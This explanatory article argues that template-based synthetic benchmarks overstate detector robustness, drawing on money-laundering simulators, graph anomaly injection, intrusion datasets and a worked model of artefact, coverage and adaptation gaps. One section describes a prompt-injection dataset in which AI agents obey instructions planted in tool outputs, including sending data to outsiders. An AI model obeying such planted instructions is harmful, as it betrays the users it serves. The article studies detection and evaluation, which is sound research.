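# Why template-based synthetic benchmarks can overstate the robustness of machine-learning detectors against adaptive adversaries

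## What is a template-based synthetic benchmark, and why are detectors tested on one?

In fraud control and computer security, a detector is a model that scores each input and flags the highest-scoring ones as probable attacks. The inputs may be bank transfers, network traffic or text. The attacks may be money laundering, network break-ins or prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a language model will read so that the model follows them. Researchers test how well a detector works by running it on a benchmark, a dataset in which the attacks are already known.

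A synthetic benchmark uses data from a computer program, called the generator, instead of records from a bank or network operator. It is template-based if the generator builds its attacks from a short list of fixed recipes (templates) and fills in new details, such as accounts, amounts and times, for each attack. The normal activity around the attacks is called background data. Injection is the step that adds attacks to this data, and is unrelated to prompt injection. Money-laundering research relies heavily on these benchmarks, and critics in that field have been the most explicit about their possible flaws.

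### Why researchers do without real data

Money laundering is the movement of illegal income through accounts and businesses until it looks legitimate. Banks have to watch for it, and they hold records that could be used to train a detector, but outsiders rarely get to see those records for legal, privacy and competitive reasons (Altman, Blanuša and colleagues, 2023, *Realistic Synthetic Financial Transactions for Anti-Money Laundering Models*). Even if the names are removed, there is a risk of de-anonymisation, which means someone works out who the people in the records are (Huda, Foo and colleagues, 2025, *AMLNet*).

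Altman and colleagues describe one of the few exceptions, a study by Starnini and co-workers of 180 million transactions over six months at a major Italian bank. That team looked for only two laundering patterns, could not be sure of finding every instance of them, and used data that other researchers apparently cannot obtain. It found about one laundering transaction in 21,000, so even a large sample would hold few examples to learn from.

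The labels are poor too. The reports banks send to the authorities often contain unverified suspicions instead of confirmed crimes, according to *AMLGENTEX* (Östman, Callisen and colleagues, 2025), most of whose authors work at Swedish banks. Laundering that nobody noticed is recorded as ordinary business, so a detector that flags it is scored as raising a false alarm. Much laundering probably does go unnoticed. *Scalable Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering* (Weber, Pareja and colleagues, 2018) cites a Europol estimate that authorities confiscate only 1% of illicit funds. Each bank also sees only the parts of a scheme that involve its own customers.

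Synthetic data can also be generated without templates, by fitting a statistical model to real data and sampling from it. *A Synthetic Data Set to Benchmark AML Methods* (2024) presents SynthAML, which was made this way from the data of the Danish bank Spar Nord and contains over 16 million synthetic transactions and 20,000 alerts. In *Tide*, van den Beukel, Rožanec and Varbanescu (2026) object that such data can show only what one institution saw, and that users cannot request a particular kind of scheme. Template-based generators let users choose the schemes, but their output is less closely tied to real data.

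### How a generator makes a laundering scheme

AMLSim, an IBM simulator that Weber and colleagues first described in 2018, set the pattern for much of the later work. The user supplies one file of accounts and another that sets how many payment partners accounts have. A script then joins the accounts into a network, with an arrow from payer to payee for each payment relation. In the code that Suzumura and Kanezashi (2021) published in *Anti-Money Laundering Datasets*, the suspicious schemes have their own parameter file, alongside those for accounts and transaction types.

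Each scheme in that file is a motif, a small recurring shape in the network. Weber and colleagues based their list of known suspicious patterns on domain expertise. In a fan-out motif, for example, one account pays several others. To create a fan-out with five recipients, the generator picks six accounts, makes one the payer, draws five amounts and five dates, and writes five transactions. Running the template again produces different accounts, amounts and dates but the same star shape.

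Östman and colleagues extended AMLSim. Their program first draws a blueprint network in which most accounts have few connections and a small number have many. It then adds normal patterns, such as regular payments between two accounts, and drops any that do not fit the blueprint, but it adds laundering patterns whether or not they fit. The program chooses the first laundering accounts uniformly at random. After that, with a user-set probability, it picks an account that has already taken part in a scheme, because some accounts appear repeatedly in real data.

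The program then assigns each payment a time and an amount. Payments within a pattern may fall at fixed intervals, at random intervals, in any order or all at once, though some patterns require a sequence. In a cycle, for example, money must reach an account before it can leave. The program draws amounts from a bell curve with its ends cut off, using one curve for honest payments and another for laundering. The user can make the laundering easier to spot by moving the two curves apart. Labelling is automatic because the program itself generates the transactions in each scheme. AMLSim saves lists of the alerted accounts and alerted transactions alongside the full ledger.

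AMLworld, the generator that Altman and colleagues built, is much more elaborate. It simulates a small economy of banks, companies and individuals who pay salaries, buy supplies and draw pensions. Some of these agents are criminals with income from nine sources, including extortion, smuggling and drugs. The simulation covers all three stages of laundering: placement (getting the money into the financial system), layering (moving it around to hide where it came from) and integration (spending it). AMLSim covers only layering. AMLworld assigns its labels by tracing illicit funds from one payment to the next. If A pays B 100 dollars of illicit funds, B passes 50 of them to C, and C passes 25 of those to D, all three payments are labeled as laundering.

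AMLworld uses eight patterns from AMLSim for the layering stage. The launderer owns or controls every account in these patterns. *Advances in Continual Graph Learning for Anti-Money Laundering Systems* (Deprez, Wei and colleagues, 2025) counts how often each pattern occurs in HI-Small, the smaller of the commonly used AMLworld datasets ("HI" stands for a higher share of illicit transactions).

| Pattern | What happens | Laundering transactions in HI-Small |
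|---|---|---|
| Fan-out | One account pays two or more others | 342 |
| Fan-in | Two or more accounts pay one | 318 |
| Gather-scatter | One account collects from several, then pays out to several | 716 |
| Scatter-gather | One account pays several intermediaries, who all pay the same final account | 626 |
| Cycle | Money passes from account to account and returns to where it began | 287 |
| Random | Money wanders through accounts that the launderer controls and does not return | 191 |
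| Bipartite | A set of input accounts pays a set of output accounts | 263 |
| Stack | As bipartite, with a further layer of accounts behind | 466 |
| No listed pattern | Laundering outside the eight shapes | 1,968 |
| All laundering | | 5,177 |

The whole set has 5,078,345 transactions, so about one in 981 is laundering. (A summary table by Altman and colleagues gives 3,600 laundering transactions for HI-Small, but the rate beside it fits 5,177.)

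The label "template-based" fits AMLworld only partly, because unlisted laundering makes up 38% of the laundering in HI-Small. In LI-Large, a set of 176 million transactions with a lower illicit share, only 19,461 of 100,604 laundering transactions follow one of the eight patterns. The rest are payments in which criminals spend their money on things like payroll and company supplies. AMLworld is therefore less template-based than its critics sometimes imply. However, Deprez and colleagues kept only the laundering that follows the listed patterns in their experiments, because they had no control over what patterns the unlisted laundering contained. They note that other researchers who classify specific patterns do the same.

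SAML-D has a longer list of patterns. To compile it, Oztas, Cetinkaya and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Anti-Money Laundering*, reviewed the literature and interviewed eight specialists for about an hour each. They arrived at 17 suspicious typologies (types of behaviour) and 11 normal ones, which share 15 network shapes. Some of the additions concern behaviour more than shape, such as payments that stay below the reporting threshold or a customer who abruptly starts paying new partners in high-risk countries. The data set has 11,658 suspicious transactions out of 9,411,384. Oztas and colleagues also checked the AMLSim data set they used for comparison and found only three of its eight advertised laundering patterns: fan-out, fan-in and cycle. They acknowledge that their own 17 cannot cover every strategy, because criminals keep changing their techniques.

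### What researchers gain

Detectors are tested on synthetic benchmarks mainly because the labels are complete. Altman and colleagues argue that synthetic data are in this respect better than real data for comparing models, because real data always contain undetected laundering. Their argument is reasonable for measuring recall, which depends on knowing the total number of attacks.

Repeatability matters almost as much. AMLSim's settings include a random seed, a number that fixes all the program's random choices, so a second team can regenerate the same data. Researchers can also change one thing at a time, which no bank's archive allows. They can make laundering rarer, or limit the data to what one of many banks would see and measure how much that bank would gain by sharing data. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) uses AMLSim for stress tests in which a laundering motif disappears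 or a telltale sign grows weaker.

Synthetic data can also be shared without putting customers at risk, because it contains no real customers. Altman and colleagues released the AMLworld data but withheld the generator's code, arguing that launderers could use it to adjust their schemes and test the results against any detection algorithms they could obtain.

Good results on these benchmarks do not guarantee good performance in the field, and the builders mostly did not claim that they do. Weber and colleagues called AMLSim a sandbox for research on topics such as scalability and explainability, and wrote that meaningful accuracy measures require real data. Altman and colleagues warn that results may not carry over one-to-one to real data.

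### Static, stochastic and adaptive attacks

Suppose a man rides the tram to work every day without a ticket. If he always stands in the rear carriage, his evasion is static, meaning that it is fixed in advance and stays the same whatever the inspectors do. If he rolls a die each morning to choose a carriage, it is stochastic, meaning that it varies at random, regardless of what the inspectors catch. If he watches where the inspectors get on and moves to the other end, it is adaptive.

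Attacks on a detector can also be static or adaptive. An adaptive attacker uses knowledge of the detector, or feedback from it, to choose or revise the attack. Template-based benchmarks are mostly static. The generator picks amounts and accounts at random, but it takes the patterns from a list written in advance, and the finished data doesn't change in response to the detector.

A detector is robust if it keeps catching attacks, at an acceptable rate of false alarms, when attackers choose their attacks with that detector in mind. A claim of robustness must limit what the attacker may do, because a launderer could otherwise evade any detector by moving no money. Security researchers call this limit an attack budget. It may cap how many transactions the attacker can alter, how much the scheme can cost, or how often the attacker can query the detector. Östman and colleagues list adaptive adversaries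 among seven difficulties that practitioners face in transaction monitoring, along with weak labels and the rarity of laundering.

### What the scores measure

In a typical test, researchers train a detector on one part of the benchmark and score it on another. Altman and colleagues sort the transactions by time, train on the earliest 60%, tune on the next 20% and test on the last 20%. They withhold account numbers from the model so that it cannot memorise who the criminals are. These are sensible precautions against leakage, but one generator, with one set of templates, still produced all three parts.

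A detector's scores become flags once somebody picks a threshold. Four measures describe the result at that threshold:

- Recall is the share of attacks that the detector flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of normal cases that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are attacks.
- F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). It is low if either of the two is low.

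When attacks are rare, precision can be very low even though recall and the false-positive rate both look respectable. *TransXion* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which 4,641 of 3,029,170 transactions are laundering, or about one in 653. At that rate, 653,000 transactions would include 1,000 illicit ones and 652,000 others. A detector with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would flag 800 of the illicit transactions and 6,520 of the others. Only 800 of its 7,320 flags would be correct, for a precision of about 11% and an F1 of 0.19. For half of the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.12%.

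Two other measures don't require choosing a threshold. AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate, is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1. Average precision (AP, which some papers report as PR-AUC) averages the precision at each level of recall, from the first attack caught to the last. Random guessing gives an AP equal to the share of attacks in the data, here 0.0015.

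The same detector shows how far apart AUC and AP can be. If it gives only a yes or a no, and a tie between an attack and a normal case counts as half a win, its AUC is 0.895, which many readers would consider good. Its AP is about 0.09, because precision is 11% for the first 80% of attacks and the detector can catch the rest only by flagging everything. The 6,520 false alarms barely lower the AUC because they are only 1% of the normal cases, but they greatly lower the AP because they outnumber the caught attacks by eight to one. An AP of 0.09 is still more than fifty times better than guessing, so the detector is useful, though it creates a lot of work.

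Measured results show the same split, though less starkly. Chen and colleagues ran XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, on AMLworld data and got an AUC of 0.963 but an AP of 0.376. How well a detector appears to do on such a benchmark therefore depends a good deal on the metric.

The rarity of attacks also makes scores hard to compare across benchmarks. Precision, F1 and AP depend on how common attacks are, while recall, the false-positive rate and AUC do not in themselves. When Altman and colleagues gave XGBoost added features describing the network around each transaction, its F1 was 63% on HI-Small but 27% on LI-Small, where laundering is about half as common. They attribute the greater difficulty of the LI sets mainly to this lower rate and to laundering patterns that last longer. A drop in AP or F1 from one data set to another may therefore reflect rarer attacks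 as well as more sophisticated ones.

Critics of template-based benchmarks argue that a detector can score well on them by recognising the templates, or traces that the generator left on its attacks, and still miss an adversary who changes tactics. Chen and colleagues recently made this argument about money laundering, saying that relying on a restricted set of templates can lead researchers to overestimate how robust their models are.

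## What can a detector learn from injected attacks besides the attack itself?

A detector trained on synthetic attacks can learn to recognize a side effect of how the attacks were generated instead of the attacks themselves. Suppose a bank trains its cashiers on forged notes from a single printer that used slightly thick paper. The cashiers may learn to feel for thickness. They will then pass every test that uses notes from that printer, but accept a forgery on ordinary paper.

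A generator artefact is a pattern that the data-generating process leaves in attack examples but that real attacks may lack. Artefacts are a separate problem from the restricted set of templates that Chen and colleagues criticise, because a generator with a thousand templates could still leave the same pattern in every attack. The artefact gap is how far a detector's benchmark score falls when the artefacts are removed.

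Researchers usually expose an artefact by writing a rule based only on the suspected artefact and running it on the benchmark. The rule uses no information about the attack itself, so a high score shows that a detector could do well on the benchmark without learning to recognise attacks. Rules this simple have scored well on respected benchmarks in several fields.

### Cliques and swaps in graph anomaly detection

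Graph anomaly detection is the search for unusual nodes in a network. Each node has a list of numbers called attributes. In a citation network, for example, a node is a scientific paper, and its attributes might record the words it uses. Few networks come with labelled anomalies, so researchers often inject their own into a normal network. *Unsupervised Graph Outlier Detection* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists eleven papers that use the same injection method.

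The recipe makes two kinds of anomaly. For a structural anomaly, the program picks 15 nodes at random and links every pair of them, forming a clique. Unrelated nodes should not be so closely connected. For a contextual anomaly, it picks a target node, draws 50 other nodes at random, finds the one whose attributes are farthest from the target's, and copies those attributes onto the target. The target keeps its old neighbours but no longer resembles them.

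Both steps leave traces that a detector can learn. Every member of a clique gains links to 14 others, and most benchmark networks are sparse. *Three Revisits to Node-Level Graph Anomaly Detection* (Gu and Zou, 2024) reports averages of 2.8 to 4.5 links per node for Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, three popular citation networks. In these networks, a clique member stands out by its number of links (its degree) alone.

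The swap also leaves a less obvious mark, because it tends to copy attributes with a large norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). Write s for a candidate's attributes, t for the target's and α for the angle between them. The squared distance is |s|² − 2|s||t| cos α + |t|². For a given target and angle, this grows with |s| once |s| is above |t| cos α. Because cos α is at most 1, and usually less, a random candidate is above that point more than half the time. Huang and colleagues conclude that the farther of two candidates is more likely than not to have the larger norm. Taking the farthest of 50 makes this slight tendency strong. In a citation network, a paper that uses very many words is far from nearly every other paper, so the program copies its attributes repeatedly.

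The norm alone separated swapped nodes from normal ones with an AUC of nearly 0.98 on the four networks Huang and colleagues tested. Gu and Zou ran a similar test on nine networks but randomly deleted some of the links in each clique. Their AUCs were 0.897 to 0.985 for the norm on swapped nodes and 0.827 to 0.967 for the number of links on clique nodes.

Huang and colleagues then combined the two marks into a rule called DegNorm, which adds a node's standardised degree to its standardised norm. They compared it with five neural detectors on data containing both kinds of anomaly.

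| Network | Anomalies | AUC of DegNorm | AUC of the best of five neural detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | Injected | 0.893 | 0.879 |
| Citeseer | Injected | 0.939 | 0.886 |
| PubMed | Injected | 0.907 | 0.921 |
| Flickr | Injected | 0.752 | 0.753 |
| Weibo | Labelled in the original data | 0.893 | 0.928 |

This comparison favours the neural detectors on the injected networks, because Huang and colleagues stopped training each one when its AUC peaked. Their new detector, which measures how much a node's neighbours differ from one another, beat DegNorm on all five networks. It was therefore possible to beat DegNorm on this benchmark, but the established detectors mostly had not.

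A crude rule can score well without exploiting an artefact of injection. In the Weibo row, DegNorm scored 0.893 on anomalies that nobody injected. Anomalous users there do not have more links than others, but their attributes vary far more (a variance of 425 against 12), so the high score presumably comes from the norm. A simple quantity is an artefact only if the generator introduced it and real anomalies need not share it.

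Huang and colleagues also made structural anomalies that kept a node's number of links the same, by replacing its neighbours with nodes from other communities. On the three citation networks, all four established detectors that were tested on both kinds of anomaly did worse on these nodes than on injected cliques of 3 to 15 nodes. The smallest fall in AUC was from 0.888 to 0.853 and the largest was from 0.897 to 0.566, for two different detectors on PubMed. On Flickr, three of the four did better. Flickr is a much denser network, where a clique of 15 hardly changes a node's number of links, and a rule based on that number had an AUC of only 0.567 on the cliques. An artefact therefore depends on the background data as well as on the recipe. The falls are only a rough measure of the artefact gap, because a rewired node is a different anomaly from a clique member and may be harder to find.

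Gu and Zou tested the swaps more directly by rescaling every node's attributes to a norm of 1 on three networks, so that detectors could no longer use the norm. AUC fell for every detector that had been doing well, and the drop was large for all but two.

Researchers still use this recipe despite these criticisms. *On the Effectiveness of Resampling for Supervised Graph Anomaly Detection* (Perosino, Di Chiara and Seba, 2026) uses 17 benchmark datasets, nine of which contain anomalies made this way. Each detector learned from 20 labelled anomalies and 80 labelled normal nodes. On the nine injected datasets, ranking nodes by norm alone gave a mean average precision (AP) of 0.256. None of the graph neural networks, in which each node gathers information from its neighbours, averaged more than 0.228. Some detectors that first flatten the network into a table scored higher than the norm ranking,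 and the best of them reached 0.325.

Perosino and colleagues also varied the number of candidates for the swap on nine networks. With one candidate, the program copies the attributes of a random node, and the norm's AP was about 1.1 times that of guessing. With 50 candidates, it was 13 times that of guessing. As the mark grew over this range, the AP of a random forest, a detector that averages many decision trees, also rose from 0.029 to 0.126, compared with about 0.024 for guessing.

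The forest may have relied on the mark, but Perosino and colleagues do not conclude that it did. They also tested swaps that choose among nodes with nearly the same norm as the target. On three networks whose attributes are word counts, every detector then did no better than guessing. On six others, the detectors that treat the network as a table each lost more than half of their earlier AP. The detectors may have relied on the norm, or a swap that preserves the norm may leave very little to detect. These tests cannot separate the two explanations, and any attempt to measure an artefact gap by changing the generator faces the same difficulty.

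A related problem affects benchmarks for classifying whole graphs, such as molecules, as normal or anomalous. Lu and Yan (2026) point out in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* that the two classes may differ in something as simple as size. They made anomalies by changing the graphs' structure but not their size, for example by replacing six-membered rings in a molecule with smaller rings and short chains while keeping the same number of atoms and bonds. Most of the 12 detectors from a standard benchmark missed many of these changes, although simple counts of small substructures picked them up. Because the changes were detectable, this result is easier to interpret than the one from the norm-preserving swaps.

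### Counters, clocks and addresses in network traffic

Intrusion detection researchers have known about artefacts for much longer. DARPA 1999 is a dataset of simulated network traffic in which software imitated hundreds of users and the organisers staged attacks. Every internet packet carries a time-to-live value, a counter that each router lowers by one so that lost packets do not circulate forever. The value at arrival depends on the sending machine's settings and its distance, not on whether the packet is harmful. *On generating network traffic datasets with synthetic attacks for intrusion detection* (Garcia Cordero, Vasilomanolakis and colleagues, 2018) reports that Mahoney and co-workers could nevertheless detect 33 attacks in the dataset because the attack packets shared the same time-to-live values. Only nine values occur in the dataset, so some of them coincided almost perfectly with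 attacks.

Garcia Cordero and colleagues describe a similar accident in a later generator. Its synthetic port scans, in which an attacker checks which services a machine offers, had the same delay between all the reply packets, so the scans could be recognized by their even spacing. Their own tool tries to avoid such marks by measuring the background traffic first and giving the attack packets matching properties. That works for attacks that don't affect other traffic, such as scans. But a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a server should also slow other users' traffic, an effect the tool can only approximate.

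An attack can also be too conspicuous to test a detector well. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) examined a recording of Mirai, malware that takes over household devices and uses them to infect others. The recording covers 119 minutes of traffic on a small wireless network of three PCs and nine smart devices. The attack starts after 74 minutes, when the normal traffic appears to stop. A neural detector called Kitsune had done well on this recording. It computes 115 features for each packet and feeds them to 12 autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce normal inputs and do badly on unusual ones. A thirteenth autoencoder combines their results.

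Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune with the boxplot method, a standard way to spot outliers. They counted packets in a ten-second sliding window and used clean traffic to set the normal range. This range runs from Q1 − 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1) to Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1), where Q1 and Q3 are the values below which a quarter and three quarters of the clean counts fall. The method marks every packet outside that range as malicious.

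| | Kitsune | Boxplot |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.968 | 0.998 |
| Recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 88.2% | 99.6% |
| Recall with no false positives | 87.3% | 99.6% |

The boxplot, which used one number per window, outperformed Kitsune, which used 115 features per packet, so this recording gives no reason to prefer the more complicated detector. Arp and colleagues stress that this does not show that the boxplot could find Mirai on a real network, where the attack would probably be a tiny share of the traffic. The result also does not show that Kitsune cannot detect other attacks.

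Newer datasets have the same problem. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) audits a benchmark of 3.6 million network flows (summaries of the traffic between two machines). Its makers recorded seven kinds of attack in a laboratory. Excluding one kind in which the attacker works through other machines, 99.5% of the attack flows came from a single address. The makers also recorded each kind of attack in its own period, after a separate recording of only normal traffic. A detector given addresses or timestamps can therefore classify much of the traffic correctly without using any other feature of it.

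A detector can learn when an attack was recorded. Roy and Minu trained LightGBM, a detector built from decision trees, on features of the traffic's behaviour, such as volumes, durations and packet sizes. It found only 35.7% of the flows in which an attacker secretly relays messages between two devices. When they added timestamps, it found 99.5%. They had sensibly kept each recording session entirely in either the training data or the test data, but the sessions for one kind of attack still came from the same period. A linear model gained nothing from the timestamps because it cannot single out several separate periods. Two detectors can thus differ by more than 60 percentage points on the same attack because only one of them can use the recording times.

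For the most covert attack, in which malware contacts its controller through ordinary-looking address lookups, the detector's recall was 27.8% when it used all features except timestamps and zero when it used only behavioural features. Roy and Minu attribute the 27.8% to the detector memorising the attacker's address. That is plausible, but the behaviour-only version also lacks port numbers and protocol details, so memorisation may not fully explain the result.

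### Unique wording in prompt-injection data

A text dataset can contain many different sentences without containing a wide variety of attacks. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) reports evidence of this in its own dataset, which consists of 12,536 records of AI agents at work, written by a language model. In each record, an agent carries out a user's task by calling tools, such as one that reads email, and each tool returns some text. In 7,036 records, that text contains a planted instruction, which the agent sometimes obeys and sometimes refuses.

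Almost all (99.7%) of the texts with planted instructions are unique, but 28.9% name an address at the same fictitious domain, ext-audit.com. No other domain accounts for even 2%. A quarter contain the same four-word sequence about a compliance review. Pinjari and Saint-Germain trace this repetition to the instructions they gave the model, which contained a single worked example for each type of record. The model varied the words around the example and kept its content. A detector could therefore spot many of the planted instructions by memorising one domain name, while learning very little about prompt injection. The domain name would not always show whether the agent had obeyed, since some of these texts come from failed attacks.

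The attacks also do largely the same thing, whichever family they were meant to belong to. Pinjari and Saint-Germain asked a model for six families of attack, including data theft, direct harm and corrupted reasoning. Of the data-theft attacks, 57% sent something to an outsider, but so did between 47% and 54% of the attacks in each of the other families. This behavior should be typical of data theft and rare in most of the others.

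A third regularity came from the order in which the jobs ran. Each record is set in a small invented world with a named user, an employer and some contacts. The program generated the different types of record in parallel, and in four of the five subject areas most worlds ended up in only one type. Pinjari and Saint-Germain wrote a lookup that ignores the agent's actions. It finds each test record's world in the training data and predicts the most common record type for that world. It classified 86.1% of test records correctly as attacked or not attacked, compared with 55.8% for always giving the more common answer. In the email area, where all types share the same worlds, it classified only 47.7% correctly. Money-laundering researchers can guard against a similar leak by withholding account numbers, as Altman and colleagues did.

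Pinjari and Saint-Germain argue that shortcuts are still not enough to solve their benchmark. They trained a simple model on six surface features, such as the number of suspicious keywords and whether the agent wrote to an outsider, and it detected only 55.4% of the successful attacks. It detected 88.0% of those in which the agent served the attacker to the end, but only 8.2% of those in which the agent returned to its task after a step or two. This is good evidence that keywords and outside addresses are insufficient, but weaker evidence about shortcuts in general, because the features did not include the names of the worlds or the specific domain ext-audit.com, which are the corpus's most conspicuous artefacts.

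### A possible artefact in laundering data

In AMLGENTEX, the simulator that Östman and colleagues built, only the normal patterns have to fit the blueprint network, and this could leave a mark on laundering similar to the clique's. If the blueprint gives an account two outgoing partners, the program cannot make it the centre of a normal fan-out to eight others, but it can make it the centre of a laundering one. The account then pays at least eight partners in a network where most accounts have only a few. Since the program also tends to reuse accounts that have already laundered money, the extra partners can accumulate on the same accounts. A detector could easily pick this up, because the number of different partners is one of the account features that Östman and colleagues suggest computing.

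This artefact is possible but has not been measured, and it might be small for several reasons. A few accounts in the blueprint have many partners for honest reasons, and fan-outs also occur among the normal patterns. Some laundering patterns will happen to fit the blueprint. After placing all the patterns, the program deletes accounts that belong to none of them, which changes the distribution of partners for all the remaining accounts. Real launderers may also have unusually many partners, in which case the extra links would be a realistic clue, like the norm on Weibo. Ranking the accounts by number of partners would be an easy way to test how well this clue identifies launderers in a particular dataset.

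Payment amounts could also reveal the laundering if the user sets the curves for honest and criminal payments far apart. But the user chooses this setting deliberately, so it is easier to see and change than a side effect of how the program places patterns.

### Do detectors actually rely on the marks?

When a rule that uses no information about attacks scores well, a detector could have earned its score in the same way, but this does not prove that any particular detector did. Some detectors miss even a strong mark of injection. On the swapped nodes in Perosino and colleagues' injected datasets, the norm alone had a mean AP of 0.41. Two of the graph neural networks reached 0.35, but two detectors built from decision trees, trained with default settings on the same 20 labelled anomalies, scored only 0.05 to 0.06. The trees had not learned the norm, although the attributes that make it up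 were in their input.

Removing a mark does not always lower a detector's scores. When Roy and Minu removed the machine addresses, LightGBM's F1, averaged over attacks and normal traffic, fell only from 88.4% to 88.1%. When they also removed ports and protocol details, it rose to 92.6%. These features had apparently made the detector depend on details of the laboratory. Using behaviour alone, it still found more than 99.8% of the floods, network scans and attacks on databases, so its high scores on these attacks did not depend on addresses or clock time.

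The measured size of an artefact gap depends on whether researchers retrain the model. Arp and colleagues studied models that identify the author of a piece of code. Competitors in programming contests often paste the same unused code into all their entries, and the models had learned to recognise it. Deleting this code from the test entries cut accuracy by 48%. When the researchers also deleted it from the training entries and retrained the models, accuracy was only 6% to 7% below the original. The original models had relied heavily on the unused code, even though most of their accuracy was achievable without it.

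Real data can contain artefacts too. Arp and colleagues combined harmless Android apps from Google's store with malicious ones from Chinese stores, as can easily happen when researchers don't check where their apps come from. The malware detector DREBIN had a recall of 96.4% on this mixture. The web address of Google's store was one of the five features that most strongly suggested an app was harmless. When the malicious apps came from Google's store instead, recall fell to 84.6%, because DREBIN had partly learned to tell the stores apart.

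A high score on a benchmark with a strong artefact is therefore poor evidence that a detector recognises attacks, even if it does. The crude rules show that this applies to the injected graph anomalies, the Mirai recording and the original form of AgentDrift. They do not show that every detector tested on those data exploited the artefact, and AMLGENTEX has not yet been shown to contain one that a detector could exploit.

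## Why is a score on fixed attacks not a measure of robustness?

Even if a benchmark were free of artefacts, its scores would not measure robustness. A score averages a detector's performance over attacks that the benchmark's builders chose, but an adaptive adversary looks for attacks that the detector misses. A detector can therefore have a high score and still fail against such an adversary.

### Four detection rates and three gaps

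Suppose a bank sets its detector's threshold so that it flags 1% of normal cases. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, advise researchers to report recall at this level. The same detector then has four different recalls, depending on where the attacks come from:

- The benchmark rate is its recall on the benchmark's own attacks, artefacts included.
- The clean rate is its recall on attacks from the same templates without the artefacts.
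- The fresh rate is its recall on new patterns that somebody chose without regard to the detector.
- The worst-case rate is its recall when the adversary always uses the affordable attack that the detector is least likely to flag.

The threshold has to stay the same throughout, or a detector could appear robust just by raising more false alarms. Subtracting each rate from the one before it gives three gaps.

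| Gap | Calculation | Why recall changes |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact gap | Benchmark rate − clean rate | The generator's marks are gone |
| Coverage gap | Clean rate − fresh rate | The patterns are unfamiliar |
| Adaptation gap | Fresh rate − worst-case rate | The adversary picks attacks to get past this detector |

The three gaps add up to the benchmark rate minus the worst-case rate, which is the amount by which the benchmark score overstates robustness.

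The worst-case rate needs a more exact definition. Call whatever the adversary wants done a job, such as moving $50,000 to a certain account within a month. Let B(j) be the set of attacks that would do job j within the attack budget. Let d(a) be the probability that the detector flags attack a, which for most detectors is either 0 or 1. Then:

worst-case rate = average over all jobs j of [the minimum of d(a) over all attacks a in B(j)]

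The minimum is inside the average because the best way to evade the detector differs from job to job. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) uses the same construction for image classifiers, but takes a maximum instead of a minimum because it measures errors rather than detections.

### A toy case

Suppose a bank flags every account that pays 8 or more recipients in a day. The benchmark has one template, a fan-out with 10 to 20 recipients, and no artefacts. The benchmark rate and the clean rate are both 100%, so the artefact gap is zero. Someone who doesn't know the rule then picks the number of recipients uniformly at random from 2 to 20. The rule catches 13 of these 19 numbers, so the fresh rate is 68% and the coverage gap is 32 percentage points. A launderer who knows the rule pays at most 7 recipients a day, so the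 worst-case rate is zero and the adaptation gap is 68 percentage points.

More data from the same template would not reveal the problem, because the rule would also catch every new fan-out of 10 to 20 recipients. Tuning the rule on the benchmark could make the rule worse. If the bank raised the limit from 8 recipients to 10, the rule would still catch every attack in the benchmark and would raise fewer false alarms, so the change would look like an improvement. But the rule's fresh rate would fall to 58%, and launderers could now pay 9 recipients a day undetected.

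The original rule can still be useful with a worst-case rate of zero, because evading it can slow the launderer down. Suppose the number of recipients each job requires is again drawn uniformly from 2 to 20, and the launderer can only choose how to spread the payments over several days. Paying 20 recipients without triggering the rule now takes three days instead of one.

| Extra days the launderer can afford | Jobs that evade the rule | Worst-case rate |
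|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 to 7 recipients | 68% |
| 1 | 2 to 14 recipients | 32% |
| 2 | All | 0% |

The same rule is therefore fairly robust against launderers in a hurry but useless at catching patient ones. A launderer with no days to spare gains nothing from knowing the rule, so the adaptation gap is zero.

The rule can also deter launderers it never catches. If each extra day costs $1,000, perhaps in rent for accounts, a job with 20 recipients costs $2,000 more than before. A launderer who expected to earn $1,500 from it will give up. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends a similar measure for image classifiers. An attacker who may change an image without limit should always succeed, so the paper suggests reporting how large a change the attacker needed instead of how often the attack worked.

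### When the benchmark score is an upper bound

Suppose the benchmark contains one fixed attack, s(j), for each job. If the adversary could also carry out that attack, then s(j) belongs to B(j), so the minimum of d over B(j) is at most d(s(j)). Averaged over all jobs, the worst-case rate is therefore at most the benchmark rate. Apart from sampling error, the benchmark score is then an upper bound on robustness, but this argument gives no lower bound. A score of 99% is compatible with a worst-case rate of zero.

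Uesato and colleagues note that in ordinary machine learning, the error on held-out data is an unbiased estimate of the expected error, whereas an error rate measured against one chosen attack is "biased downwards from the true adversarial risk". Testing on more attacks of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but does not change the bias.

A low score on fixed attacks is more informative than a high one. A detector that misses these attacks isn't robust, because an adversary can use them, but catching them all doesn't show that it would catch others. Carlini and colleagues call defending against non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient". *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does.

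The bound holds only if the adversary can use the benchmark's attacks. Suppose the launderers in a benchmark always spread their payments over three days, while real launderers have to finish in one. In the toy case, the rule would then score 0% on the benchmark but have a worst-case rate of 68%. A benchmark can also understate robustness if its jobs are harder to detect than real ones.

The artefact gap and the coverage gap can each be negative. An artefact might mislead the detector instead of helping it, as ports and protocol details apparently did in Roy and Minu's tests. New patterns may also be easier to detect than the benchmark's. In AMLworld's LI-Large data, Altman and colleagues found no fan-out with more than 18 accounts. A detector trained on that data might detect a fan-out to 200 accounts more easily, even though its training data contained none that large.

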